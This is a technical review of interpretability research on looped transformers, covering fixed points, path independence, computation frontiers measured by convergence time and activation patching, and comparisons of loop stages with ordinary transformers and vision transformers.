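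They retrained 12 prefix-sum networks to test whether path independence causes the improvement. Starting half of the training examples from random states raised both the score and the accuracy, as did varying the number of iterations. Adding a penalty that pushed apart the final states reached from different starts lowered both. These results are better evidence of causation than a correlation, but each change could also affect accuracy directly. Random starts train the network to recover from bad states, and the penalty competes with the task objective.

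These networks don't have to end at a fixed point. One maze network ended in different cycles depending on whether it used plain looping or Broyden's method, yet it scored 0.99 and solved over 99.9% of the mazes either way. On this view, the starting state only has to stop affecting the outcome. Anil and colleagues write that such networks only have to "learn where to stop", which doesn't specify how they get there.

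### Two loops with the same fixed point

Very different computations can end at the same fixed point. In the prefix-sum task, the answer at each position is 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even. Let bᵢ be the digit at position i and sᵢ the current answer there, and let ⊕ give 1 if two digits differ and 0 if they are equal. One possible loop is

sᵢ ← sᵢ₋₁ ⊕ bᵢ,

which combines the previous position's answer with the current digit. Another loop reaches two positions back:

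sᵢ ← sᵢ₋₂ ⊕ bᵢ₋₁ ⊕ bᵢ.

Anything before the start of the string counts as 0. For the string 101101, the correct answers are 110110, and the two loops reach them like this:

| Loop | One position per loop | Two positions per loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000000 | 000000 |
| 1 | 101101 | 111011 |
| 2 | 111011 | 110101 |
| 3 | 110000 | 110110 |
| 4 | 110101 | 110110 |
| 5 | 110111 | 110110 |
| 6 | 110110 | 110110 |

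Both models are path-independent, and their states are identical from loop 6 onwards. By loops 7 to 10 both have settled on the same answer, and the states from those loops don't show which model reached it faster.

### What late loops can't reveal

*When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, turns this into a general objection to common ways of studying looped transformers. If the state reaches a fixed point before the last few loops, skipping some of those loops can't change the output. The Jacobians of those loops must be the same, because they are derivatives of the same map at the same state. Features extracted from the states must also be the same in each of those loops, and so must any diagram of the model's computation built from those features. None of these results depends on what the model did before it settled.

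The proof is that F(h*; x) = h*, so everything computed from the state stays constant. It extends to states that have nearly settled. If each late loop moves the state by at most ε, skipping k of them changes the state by at most k·ε, and later loops shrink that difference if the loop is contracting. Blayney and colleagues had already proved that attention patterns stabilize along with the state, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this result anticipated theirs.

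A looped transformer without step numbers applies the same map every time, so skipping any k of its T loops gives exactly the state after T − k loops, regardless of which loops are skipped. The skipping test therefore shows only whether T − k loops are enough. An appendix to the paper describes a finer version of the test, in which the answer is preserved only if the skipped loops come late enough, but that is hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of skipping.

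To see how much these measurements miss, Zhang and colleagues trained 64 small looped transformers on two tasks, prefix sum (also called prefix parity) and adding 1 to a binary number. They varied input injection, position information and the rule for choosing the number of loops, with four random seeds for each combination. All 64 had perfect accuracy at the lengths they were trained on. On longer inputs, accuracy ranged from 0 to 1, and even among models that differed only in their random seed, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.95.

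The usual measurements couldn't rank these models by accuracy on longer inputs. Skipping one loop preserved every correct answer in all 50 models that had solved enough problems for the test. The similarity between successive Jacobians was always high, from 0.85 to 0.99. No measure of similarity between loops had a rank correlation with accuracy on longer inputs above 0.32 in absolute value. In the last third of the loops, each model's state changed by less than 1% per loop on problems it had solved. That fits the explanation that the states had nearly settled, although the paper acknowledges that small steps don't prove the loop was contracting.

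### Measuring when each position is finished

Zhang and colleagues propose measuring the part of the run before the state settles. After every loop t, they decode the model's answer ŷᵢ(t) at each position i of an input of length n. The convergence time is the first loop from which the answer never changes again:

τ(n, i) = min { k : ŷᵢ(t) = ŷᵢ(T) for all t from k to T }.

In the table for 101101, the slow loop has convergence times of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 at the six positions, and the fast loop has 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3. A position counts as converged only once its answer never changes again. Under the slow loop, position 4 happens to be correct after loop 1, then becomes wrong, and stays correct only from loop 4, so its convergence time is 4 rather than 1. An input with 32 positions needs 32 loops at one position per loop and 16 loops at two positions per loop.

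How the longest convergence time grows with n suggests how the model computes the answer. If it stays constant, the model probably uses a shortcut that handles all positions at once. If it grows logarithmically, the model could be combining neighbours in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, which covers 32 positions in five rounds. If it grows linearly, the model works through the input in order.

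As a check, the team built a version of the parity task that revealed only one more digit per loop, so the model had to process the digits in order. The longest convergence time then grew by exactly one loop per digit. The measure can still miss an answer that the state already contains but the output layer cannot yet read, and it applies only to inputs that the model solves.

### A speed set by the training budget

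The next experiments used group word problems, the kind of rearrangement task that FPRM also solved. The model reads a list of rearrangements and has to give the combined effect so far at every position. S4 consists of the 24 rearrangements of four objects, S5 consists of the 120 rearrangements of five, and A5 contains 60 of those 120. In prefix parity, the smallest problem of this kind, each digit either swaps two objects or leaves them alone.

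On S4 and A5, every model that learned the task worked through the list in order. Its correct answers formed a block that started at the first position and grew by a nearly constant number of positions v per loop. The edge of this block is the computation frontier. Its speed depended on how many loops T the model had for an input of length n in training, as the results for S4 show:

| Loops allowed in training | Positions per loop needed | Measured speed v |
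|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| n | 1 | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 |

Over 23 models, speed followed v ≈ n/T, with a fitted exponent of 0.98 ± 0.04, where 1 would be exact proportionality. This is possibly because the training loss rewards correct final answers but not finishing early. Zhang and colleagues present the law only as a regularity, because they haven't shown that faster methods were equally easy to learn. The law also has exceptions on parity, where the speed never fell below about 1 to 1.5 however many loops were available, and on A5, where it reached only about 2.5 when a speed of 4 was needed to finish within the budget.

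If a model advances through a list at a constant speed, its accuracy should grow in proportion to the number of loops. One S5 model advanced one position per loop, so after 4, 8, 16 and 32 loops it should have solved 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the positions in lists of 32. The measured accuracies were 13%, 26%, 51% and 99%.

The frontier can also reach the end without the model settling on a stable answer. Small S4 models trained with about 8 loops for lists of 32 solved 69% of the positions with 8 loops and 97% with 16, but only 78% with 48, a case of overthinking. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend stopping after n/v loops, when the frontier should have reached the end. Movahedi and colleagues instead stop when the state has nearly stopped changing, which can't work well if the state keeps changing after it reaches the answer. However, the frontier rule only works when the speed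 and the amount of work are known. Both are known for a list of 32 rearrangements, but you can't tell how many steps a maths question in English takes from its length.

### Disturbing the frontier

A growing block of correct answers could be a side effect of how the outputs become readable. Zhang and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the frontier is part of the computation. Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal state with a state from another run. They replaced one position's state after a chosen loop, let the remaining loops run, and recorded which answers became wrong.

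Damage at an earlier position didn't affect positions that the frontier had already passed, but it did affect those the frontier hadn't reached. The boundary between the two groups moved at the speed measured from the outputs. Positions before the patched one were never affected, but this was probably inevitable. Without position information, these models can tell the order of the list only if attention is limited to earlier positions, which also prevents damage from spreading backwards.

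The test also showed whether a model restores an answer it has already computed, which the speed doesn't measure. When the patched position already had its answer, an A5 model restored it almost every time, with an average damage of 0.02 at that position. In S4 and S5 models, the damage was between 0.95 and 0.99, so the wrong value stayed. The same difference appeared with larger patches, in which the researchers copied the solved part of one list's state into a run on another. The S4 model kept the copied answers, while the A5 model returned to the correct ones.

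The A5 model seems to return to the correct state after being disturbed, while the S4 model seems to have many fixed points and to stay at whichever one the frontier, or a researcher, has moved it to. This interpretation goes beyond the paper, but it suggests that a model can run a systematic procedure without being path-independent.

### Which measurement predicts success?

Zhang and colleagues then compared how well several measurements predict accuracy on longer inputs. For each of three tasks, they trained 16 models that differed only in random seed and measured them at lengths up to 32. The table gives each measurement's rank correlation with accuracy on the longer inputs. Frontier completion is how much of a 32-position input the frontier covers within the normal number of loops.

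| Measurement | S4 | A5 | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier completion | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Frontier speed | 0.87 | – | 0.38 |
| Similarity of successive states | −0.02 | −0.77 | 0.01 |
| Similarity of successive Jacobians | −0.61 | −0.79 | 0.11 |
| Asymptotic alignment score | 0.31 | −0.66 | 0.21 |

Path independence was never the best predictor. It came closest on parity, where it separated the more successful half of the models from the rest slightly better than frontier speed did, but less well than frontier completion.

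The comparison favours frontier completion, however, because measuring it requires the correct answer at every position, which makes it close to measuring accuracy at the longest training length. The alignment score uses no correct answers. The A5 results also don't contradict Anil and colleagues, whose hypothesis concerns networks that have learned their training task. Only about a third of the A5 models trained from scratch did so, and a failed model can reach the same useless state from every start. Late-loop measurements were also informative on A5, with strong correlations of −0.77 and −0.79, and they identified models that had stopped computing too early.

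The paper also gives conflicting lengths for the longer inputs. They are 64 and 128 in the main text but 32 and 64 in an appendix, and 32 was one of the training lengths.

### The effect of sharing weights

Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found that ordinary transformers learn parallel methods on this family of tasks, and they attribute the change to a serial frontier to weight tying. To test this, they built models 12 layers deep with different numbers of distinct sets of weights, from one (a looped transformer) to twelve (an ordinary one). In half of the experiments, all models had the same width, so those with more sets had more parameters. In the other half, models with more sets were narrower, so all had the same number of parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct positions on lists of 64.

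| Sets of weights | S4, equal width | S4, equal parameters | A5, equal width | A5, equal parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (looped) | 21 | 21 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 27 | 28 | 23 | 15 |
| 3 | 30 | 27 | 17 | 5 |
| 4 | 30 | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| 6 | 32 | 25 | 23 | 5 |
| 12 (ordinary) | 26 | 15 | 15 | 5 |

With equal parameter counts, the ordinary transformer did worst on S4, and every model with three or more sets of weights failed to learn A5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reusing weights is a helpful bias. But models with two sets did better than fully looped ones in all four comparisons, and at equal width the looped models came last on both tasks. Some reuse seems to help when parameters are scarce, but complete reuse isn't best. The table also reports accuracy, which doesn't show whether a model works in order or in parallel.

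All these models have at most 25 million parameters and were trained on artificial tasks with a correct answer at every position. The team left out Huginn and Ouro because in ordinary text it is hard to decide which token should contain which intermediate result. Even on prefix sums, the frontier has a limited range. On a public benchmark, two of four models trained on 32 digits were nearly perfect on 128, but none solved a string of 256. Labovich's looped transformers handled 512 digits with attention restricted to nearby positions. This fits Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that unrestricted attention makes the frontier fragile on long inputs.

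### Saddles and slow points along the way

The objection applies to comparisons between late loops, but Sussillo and Barak's fixed-point search, made for recurrent networks, can also find saddles and slow points that the state passed without settling. If a state lingers near a saddle at loop 5 of 30, the eigenvectors there describe an early part of the run, including the directions in which the state can leave. This is an inference from how the method works, since nobody appears to have tried it on these models. A natural place to try it would be the wrong sudoku grid that HRM keeps for several rounds before jumping to the solution.

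With causal attention, a moving frontier can be described in terms of fixed points. Once the states of the first ten tokens stop changing, those ten are at a fixed point of their own, whatever happens at later tokens. A frontier that advances two positions per loop would pass through a series of partial fixed points, each covering two more tokens than the last. This description holds only if the states settle, not just the decoded answers.

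Even the final state can contain traces of the method. In the parity example, flipping the settled answer at position 3 changes position 4 one loop later under the slow loop, and position 5 under the fast one. Each loop responds the same way at every late step, so comparing successive steps is useless, but the two loops respond differently from each other. This test would have failed in the models that Zhang and colleagues patched, where solved positions no longer reacted to damage at earlier positions.

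A computation also doesn't have to pass through any slow points, or nearly stationary states. Both parity loops change at least one digit on every loop until they finish, so a search for slow points would find only the final answer. For such models, researchers have to examine the intermediate states.

### Intermediate results inside Huginn

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for intermediate results in Huginn. They gave it short arithmetic problems such as 2·3 + 1 and told it to write only the answer. If the loops worked like a hidden chain of thought, the intermediate result 6 should become prominent in the state before the answer 7.

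The analysis used two decoders to read the states. The logit lens applies the model's output layer directly to an intermediate state, while the coda lens first passes the state through Huginn's two final layers. Both rank every token in the vocabulary from most to least likely. The analysis covered 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and where both numbers were single digits.

The intermediate result and the final answer both rose in the ranking during the first few loops, with the final answer usually ahead. Around loop 6 the two briefly changed places in most examples, which might mean that Huginn was using the intermediate result to revise its answer. Lu and colleagues don't pursue this. They conclude that there is little evidence of a hidden chain of thought, but they don't rule it out.

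They read only the last token's state, but Huginn may keep an intermediate result elsewhere. For 2·3 + 1, the model could compute 6 at the token where the multiplication ends and let the last token attend to it. The readings also depended heavily on the decoder. After the first layer of the loop, the logit lens gave digits, while the coda lens gave words such as "answer" for the same state. After the fourth layer, the logit lens gave unrelated words such as "friendships", and the coda lens gave digits. Such differences between layers would persist even after Huginn settled at a cyclic fixed point.

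A separate test supports the sceptical reading, because Huginn's loops replaced very little of the written reasoning on GSM8K. Without written steps, its accuracy rose only from 3.1% with 4 loops to 4.9% with 32, and using up to 256 loops didn't improve it further. With written steps and 64 loops, it reached 24.9% under strict scoring and 38.1% under lenient scoring.

### Following a chain of facts

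Small models trained for a single purpose give clearer results. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) trained looped transformers on invented facts that link one entity to another. A two-hop question resembles "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*", where the model would first have to find John Lennon, the bridge entity, and then Yoko Ono.

In a model with four layers and two loops, the bridge became readable at the token for the first relation ("performer"), and the answer became readable later, at the token for the second ("spouse"). The researchers then corrupted the first half of the question and found that restoring the correct state at the first relation's token, at any layer of the first loop, helped recover the answer. The model was therefore using the bridge to produce the answer. This result is also a reason to look beyond the last token in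 Huginn.

Looping helped when a question combined facts that the model had seen only individually in training. An ordinary eight-layer transformer could find the bridge for these questions but not the answer. Kohli and colleagues explain that its later layers had never learned the second fact, whereas a looped model can use the same stored fact in any loop.

Longer chains needed more loops. A model trained on chains of up to 12 hops with eight loops could follow chains of up to 19 hops when run for more loops. In an earlier version of the experiment, patching showed that the model's apparent success with 80 hops was due to guessing the answer from the last few relations. The team then redesigned the facts so that this shortcut no longer worked. A correct answer after many loops is therefore weak evidence that the model took the intermediate steps.

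In these models, stability is also a less reliable sign that the computation is finished. Their confidence in the correct answer rose, peaked and then declined as the loops continued. At other times, the prediction barely changed between two loops while it was still uncertain, so the stopping rule that Geiping and colleagues use for Huginn often ended the run too early. Kohli and colleagues got better results by also requiring the prediction to be confident. Their threshold for a small change was 0.01, twenty times as large as the one used for Huginn, which may explain some of the early stops. A pause before the answer would also be a good place to look for a slow point.

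### One loop, different steps

In each model that Zhang and colleagues measured, the frontier moves at a nearly constant speed, but this isn't true of every looped transformer. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained models to follow arrows through a graph and name the node eight steps from the start. Training scored only the final answer. When they decoded the state after each loop, they found that the same model advanced mainly one node per loop in some examples and mainly two in others, then stayed at the answer.

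However, models didn't always stay at the answer. When a model trained with six loops ran one more loop on new graphs, it moved to the node after the answer in 48.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues controlled this step by training a small linear layer to adjust the state before the extra loop, without changing the model's own weights. One such layer made the model move one node further in 99.6% of cases, and another made it move two nodes further in 98.2%. The same weights can therefore carry out different steps depending on the state they receive.

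Much of this control works through attention. In three models of this kind, copying only the attention patterns from an adjusted run into an unadjusted one raised the success rate for the one-node step from 39.2% to 61.6% on average. The effect was clearer in Ouro 2.6B, fine-tuned to track a letter as it passed from person to person. Copying the patterns of 16 attention heads in the fourth loop produced 248 correct answers out of 256, while without copying there were none. Because the linear layers were trained to produce these effects, the experiments show what the loops can do, but the models may not choose their steps in the same way without this adjustment.

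### A learned search, step by step

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, give the most detailed account of intermediate steps, but their model is not a looped transformer. It appends its last output vector to the input as an extra token, six times in all, and leaves the earlier tokens unchanged. In the version they analysed most closely, the model can use only these six vectors when it writes its answer. The task is to decide which of two nodes can be reached from a starting node.

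To find out what each vector contributes, Cheng and Zhang made pairs of graphs that differ in two links at a chosen distance from the starting node, which reverses the correct answer. They then moved one vector from the first graph's run into the second's and let the model continue. When the changed links were close to the start, vectors from early steps could reverse the model's answer. When the links were further away, only vectors from later steps could reverse it, as expected if the model searches outwards from the starting node.

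They also removed parts of the model to find out which ones the search needs. Eight of its 20 attention heads and MLPs were enough to reproduce 90.9% of the full model's choices on longer problems, compared with 55.8% for random sets of eight. One attention head in the last layer uses the nodes reached so far to look up where their links lead, and the MLP in that layer helps add the result to the next vector. Six steps were enough for chains of up to 12 links, so a single step must sometimes cover more than one link.

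None of this required a fixed point. Running the model for five or seven steps barely changed its accuracy, but Cheng and Zhang didn't test whether its vectors settle. They also leave open whether a looped transformer would learn the same search. The transplant test could be used directly on a looped transformer, by swapping the states of two matched graphs after each loop and recording when the answer changes.

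## What do looped models reveal about ordinary transformers?

Most large language models are ordinary transformers, which have no loop that could settle to a fixed point. But their layers take on different roles in a regular order, and several looped models go through much the same order in every loop. What researchers have learned about loops, including their fixed points, might therefore also apply to ordinary models.

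### Stages of inference

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers from ordinary language models and swapped adjacent ones. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers kept more. From this and further experiments on eight models, they proposed four stages of inference. The first layers combine information from neighbouring tokens (detokenization). The next ones add detail about the task and the things the text mentions (feature engineering). Around the middle, the state starts to move towards a next-token prediction (prediction ensembling), and the last layer removes features that only add noise to that prediction (residual sharpening).

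*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes three stages instead and proposes a cause. In the early layers, which span at most about a fifth of the depth, tokens spread their attention widely. Then the first token's vector becomes hundreds or thousands of times longer than the others (a "massive activation"). Most attention heads now attend mainly to that token, which has almost nothing to pass on, so little information moves between tokens until about 85% of the way through the layers. In the last layers, the vectors return to similar lengths and tokens attend mainly to nearby tokens.

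The middle stage also compresses the state, in the sense that most of its total squared length lies along one direction. Suppose the first of a text's 100 tokens has a vector of length 1,000 and the others have vectors of length 10. The first contributes 1,000,000 to the sum of squared lengths and the others contribute 9,900 together, so at least 99% of the sum lies along the first vector's direction. This compression doesn't show that the tokens have become alike, because the other 99 vectors may still differ from one another as much as before.

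To test the cause, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The massive activation didn't form, the share of heads that focused on the first token fell from at least 85% to zero, and the compression disappeared. In Pythia 410M, the middle stage begins at layer 5 for every input.

### A score for how widely attention spreads

To compare such stages between models, Blayney and colleagues use the Mixing Score. For each token, it takes the entropy of the token's attention weights, which is zero if all attention goes to one token and highest if it is evenly spread. It divides this by the highest entropy possible at that position, then averages over the tokens:

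Mixing Score = 1/(T − 1) · Σ H(Aᵢ)/log i, for i from 2 to T.

Here T is the number of tokens, Aᵢ holds token i's attention weights, and H(Aᵢ) is the sum of −α·log α over those weights. The first token can attend only to itself, so the score leaves it out. An example with four tokens:

| Token | Attention to tokens 1, 2, 3, 4 | Entropy as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, –, –, – | left out |
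| 2 | 0.5, 0.5, –, – | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0, – | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | log 2/log 4 = 0.5 |

The score is (1 + 0 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' original version averages the entropy over all tokens, including the first. Even when divided by log T, it gives only 0.57 for four tokens that spread their attention as evenly as possible, because early tokens have fewer tokens to attend to. The revised version gives 1.

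A head scores zero whether every token attends only to itself, only to the previous token, or only to the first token, so you can't tell from a low score where the attention goes. Two models can therefore have the same scores from layer to layer and still compute different things.

### One loop compared with one ordinary pass

Blayney and colleagues computed the score for the prelude, one pass through the looped block, and the coda. They then correlated these scores with those of an ordinary model at the same relative depths. The table gives the average over four loops for Ouro and over the first eight for the others.

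| Looped model | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted Llama | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.89 |
| Parcae 770M | Parcae of the same size, trained with one loop | 0.81 |
| Ouro 1.4B | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.47 |
| Huginn | Llama 3.2 1B | −0.24 |

They write that each loop of Ouro closely mirrors a whole pass through a Llama model, but the average correlation across the four loops was only moderate, at 0.47. It was 0.64 in the first loop and averaged about 0.41 in the other three.

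The two high correlations partly reflect layers outside the loop. The prelude and coda run only once, so they contribute the same scores to all eight comparisons. They make up 8 of the 14 layers in the retrofitted Llama and two thirds of the layers in Parcae. A correlation for the looped layers alone would be a stricter test.

The retrofitted Llama also inherited its layers from the model it resembles. Its looped block repeats Llama's middle stages, while the prelude and coda handle the first and last ones. Retraining evidently left these roles in place. The Parcae comparison is more informative because both models were trained from scratch. Their stages match each other but differ from those of older language models, which Blayney and colleagues attribute to details of Parcae's architecture.

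Ouro was also trained from scratch, but its training scored the model's prediction after every loop. Even the first loop had to produce a usable prediction, which encouraged each loop to resemble a complete pass. To rule this out as the only cause, Blayney and colleagues trained small models that always ran four loops and were scored only on the final prediction. The looped blocks had 4, 8 or 12 layers, with two layers before and two after. All of these models developed stages that repeated in every loop and resembled those of an ordinary 12-layer model. Adding input injection made the last loop more similar to the ordinary model and the earlier loops less similar.

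Ouro 2.6B has a block of 48 layers, which its developers made by duplicating the 24 layers of the 1.4B model partway through training. Each half of the block goes through Llama-like stages by itself. The layers seem to have kept the roles they had before the duplication, although half of them now sit at a different depth.

A looped model can repeat the same pattern of attention without its state reaching a fixed point. Ouro repeats its stages over its usual four loops while its state keeps drifting, and the stages change only when the model runs for much longer. In Huginn, the stages stayed nearly constant even on the prompt with the largest orbit.

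### Why Huginn looks different

Huginn's Mixing Scores don't resemble those of any ordinary model that Blayney and colleagues know of. They suspect its normalization is the cause. Huginn rescales the running sum twice in every layer, so no token's vector can grow much longer than the others, and massive activations can't form. Ouro rescales the running sum only at the end of each loop. Massive activations can build up within a loop before this step removes them, which may be why Ouro resembles Llama more closely in attention than in compression.

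Blayney and colleagues then tried to remove the stages from the retrofitted Llama, where the MLP in the second layer produces the massive activations. When they set that MLP's output to zero, the model's stages no longer resembled those of ordinary Llama.

This supports the explanation, but the retrofitted Llama had learned to rely on massive activations before losing them. A model that never had any might develop similar stages in another way. Retraining Huginn without the extra normalization would be a better test, since Huginn also differs from the other models in training data and number of loops.

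### What the layers contribute to an answer

Attention patterns show where information can move, and Blayney and colleagues also measured what the state contains, using ARC-Easy, a set of science questions easier than those in ARC-Challenge. They trained a linear probe for every layer of every loop to pick the right answer from the state after that layer, averaged over all tokens. They also read the state with the logit lens.

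In ordinary models, the probe does best in the middle layers, and the logit lens does best near the end. The looped models broadly repeat this pattern in each loop. But Ouro has no coda, so each loop has to end with a state that the output layer can read. The early layers of the next loop then make the state less readable, so the logit lens becomes less accurate at first and recovers towards the end of the loop.

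Probe accuracy on Huginn rose sharply over about the first ten loops and then levelled off. The loops therefore improved the information in the state, even though Huginn's attention doesn't follow the usual stages. Later loops didn't make any of the four models noticeably more certain of the next token, so the extra computation doesn't simply sharpen a prediction the first loop already made.

### Cutting an ordinary model into a loop

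*Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* turns some of an ordinary model's layers into a loop. This retrofitting is possible because every layer adds its output to the same running sum, so an earlier layer can make some use of a later layer's output, even though it never received that output during the original training.

TinyLlama, for example, has 22 layers, numbered 0 to 21. McLeish and colleagues kept layers 0–3 as the prelude, 10–17 as the looped block and 18–21 as the coda, and discarded layers 4–9. The looped model has about 73% of the original's parameters, not counting the word embeddings. A new linear layer, the adapter, injects the input. They then trained the whole model with random starting states and loop counts, as in Huginn, but increased the average number of loops during training.

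The model has lost some of its layers, so it must first recover its general language ability, a phase that McLeish and colleagues call healing. They trained it on 26 billion tokens of educational web text and then on another 26 billion tokens of mixed web, general and maths data. The looped model in the table used an average of four loops during training. The ordinary TinyLlama went through the same two training phases.

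| Model | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, 1 loop | 31.6% | 36.2% | 26.5% | 9.7% |
| Looped, 32 loops | 37.7% | 44.8% | 51.2% | 14.2% |
| Ordinary TinyLlama | 36.5% | 44.4% | 45.2% | 12.8% |

With 32 loops, the looped model clearly beat the ordinary model on GSM8K, but it passes a text through 4 + 8·32 + 4 = 264 layers, compared with 22 for the ordinary model. Its small lead on MATH, a set of harder maths problems, disappears if the ordinary model skips the healing phase, which it doesn't need, and so scores 14.4%. Healing did help the looped model, whose accuracy on ARC-Challenge with 32 loops was only 32.7% without it.

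McLeish and colleagues tested a loop made from Llama's layers and estimated that the same model with random starting weights would need at least 950 billion tokens of training to catch up. Layers from an ordinary model can therefore be useful in a loop, but this doesn't mean they were close to a fixed point in the original model.

The adapter alone can create a fixed point. If a model repeats a layer that adds 1 to a number, the number grows forever. If an adapter halves the number before each repetition, the number settles, although the layer itself hasn't changed. The real adapters also shrink the old state, and training changes the layers as well. The retrofitted Llama's settling is therefore a property of the new loop, including its adapter and the further training on tens of billions of tokens.

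In *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, Shapiro (2026) made a looped version of Qwen2.5-0.5B that kept the original weights unchanged and trained only 6 million new parameters. With one loop, it did about as well as the original model on a set of ARC questions. With more loops, and training that also graded the intermediate steps, it learned to carry out one step of a task per loop. It solved 83.8% of the problems, compared with 84.0% for a version that trained 180 million parameters. The model kept taking steps after a problem should have ended, so a loop made from ordinary layers can be useful without having a fixed point at the answer.

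*Encode, Think, Decode* (Koishekenov, Lipani and Cancedda, 2025) adds no parameters. It trains a base model further while repeating a small group of layers that seem most important for reasoning. McLeish and colleagues describe the improvements as modest and note that the method uses neither input injection nor a variable number of loops. Because the further training changes the weights, the results can't show what the original layers would have done in a loop.

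### Swapping layers without retraining

The experiments by Lad and colleagues avoid this problem because they leave all weights unchanged. If swapping two adjacent layers does little harm, it might seem that the layers perform nearly the same operation and the model is already close to a loop.

But layers can also tolerate a swap if they make small, independent changes. Let layer 7 add f(h) to the state and layer 8 add g(h). In the normal order, the result is

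h + f(h) + g(h + f(h)),

and after the swap it is

h + g(h) + f(h + g(h)).

If two layers add updates f and g to the hidden state h, and neither update much affects the other, applying the layers in either order gives a result close to h + f(h) + g(h). For example, swapping a layer that adds 3 with one that adds 5 doesn't change the result, even though the layers perform different operations and neither would converge if the model repeated it.

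The results of deleting a layer are similarly ambiguous. If removing it does little damage, its update was probably small or unimportant for the prediction on that input, but the layer might have a large effect on another state. Repeating a layer in place would come closer to testing a loop, but unchanged accuracy after one or two repetitions wouldn't show that the state was approaching a limit.

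### Replacing many layers with a few

A stronger test is whether a few repeated blocks can reproduce everything an ordinary model computes on the way to its answer. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* (Jacobs, Fel and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. The paper proposes that the layers of a trained vision transformer fall into a few consecutive phases, and that one block per phase, applied repeatedly, can replace all of the layers.

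To find the phases, they measured how similar each layer's state was to every other layer's and divided the network where neighbouring groups of layers differed most. They then trained a new model, Raptor, with one block per phase, to reproduce the original model's state after every layer. At first, each block received the correct state from the original model and had to predict the next one. Later, Raptor had to continue from its own predictions, so that it learned to cope with its own errors. When trained only on the correct states, Raptor reached an accuracy of 3.9%.

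The original was DINOv2 ViT-B, an image model with 12 layers. The table also shows ViT-S, a smaller ordinary model from the same family. ImageNet measures how well a model classifies photographs, and ADE20k measures how well it labels image regions. NYUv2 measures errors in estimated distances, so lower is better.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k score | NYUv2 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor, 2 blocks | 81.2% | 39.6 | 0.648 |
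| Raptor, 3 blocks | 83.0% | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Raptor, 4 blocks | 83.2% | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S | 80.9% | 44.6 | 0.600 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 84.5% | 47.5 | 0.578 |

Two blocks recovered 96% of the original model's classification accuracy. On the other tasks, which need more detailed information about each patch, even four blocks did worse than the smaller ordinary model. Repeated blocks can evidently reproduce the information needed for classification better than the whole state.

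Jacobs and colleagues also swapped layers in DINOv2 itself, without training a replacement. Swapping layers within a phase preserved accuracy, but swapping them between phases made the model fail. This is better evidence that layers in the same phase have related functions, though the argument about small, independent updates applies here too.

Other findings make the link to a loop less direct. Raptor's blocks receive a learned signal for the layer they are imitating, so the map changes slightly from one step to the next. In one comparison, adding this signal raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.2%. Raptor also reproduced the states of untrained vision transformers better than those of trained ones. Part of the effect must therefore come from the architecture, in which each layer adds an update to a running sum, rather than from training.

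Training can still strengthen the effect. When Jacobs and colleagues randomly skipped layers while training small vision transformers, the layers' states became more similar and Raptor reproduced them better. This makes sense because a layer whose neighbour is often skipped has to work with states from different depths.

They also report that the direction of each token's vector converges in DINOv2's late layers while its length keeps growing. They measured this by cosine similarity with the final state, which is 1 at the last layer by definition. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it can also make a loop look settled while its state is still growing. After a small disturbance, the direction moved back towards its original path, which they interpret as self-correction. Growth in length can produce part of this effect. If a disturbance keeps a length of 1 while the state grows from 10 to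 20, the angle it causes falls by about half without any correction.

### No shared map

The main objection to fixed points in ordinary transformers is that a fixed point is defined for a single map, and layers without shared weights apply different maps. Even if a state has barely changed for several layers, any later layer could still move it.

This remains true even if several layers happen to leave the same state unchanged. Consider three layers that act on a single number:

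h ← 0.5·h + 1, then h ← 0.9·h + 0.2, then h ← 3·h − 4.

Each of the three layers leaves 2 unchanged. A state that starts at 2.01 moves to 2.005, 2.0045 and 2.0135, so it looks settled. But the third layer triples the distance from 2, so repeating that layer would drive the state away. If a fourth layer adds 5, the state moves to about 7, which we could not have predicted from the three small steps.

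Real models show similar late changes. In the language models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied, the first token's massive activation persists through most of the middle layers, and the last layers remove it. In DINOv2, the token that summarizes the whole image changes direction most sharply near the end. Someone who saw only the earlier layers could easily mistake a temporary phase for a final state.

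The standard tools also lose part of their meaning in an ordinary model, where each layer has its own Jacobian and a disturbance passes through each layer once. Researchers can multiply these Jacobians to measure how much a disturbance grows between layer 8 and layer 12, but they can't use the product to predict long-run behavior, because the model stops after its last layer. They could repeat layer 8 by itself and look for its fixed points, but the model applies that layer only once.

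A single map can fit the states of an ordinary model even when its layers differ. Suppose three layers add 1, 2 and 1, so that a state moves from 0 to 1, 3 and 4. A function that takes 0 to 1, 1 to 3 and 3 to 4 fits this path perfectly. Such a fit is informative only if it also predicts the model's states on other inputs and after disturbances.

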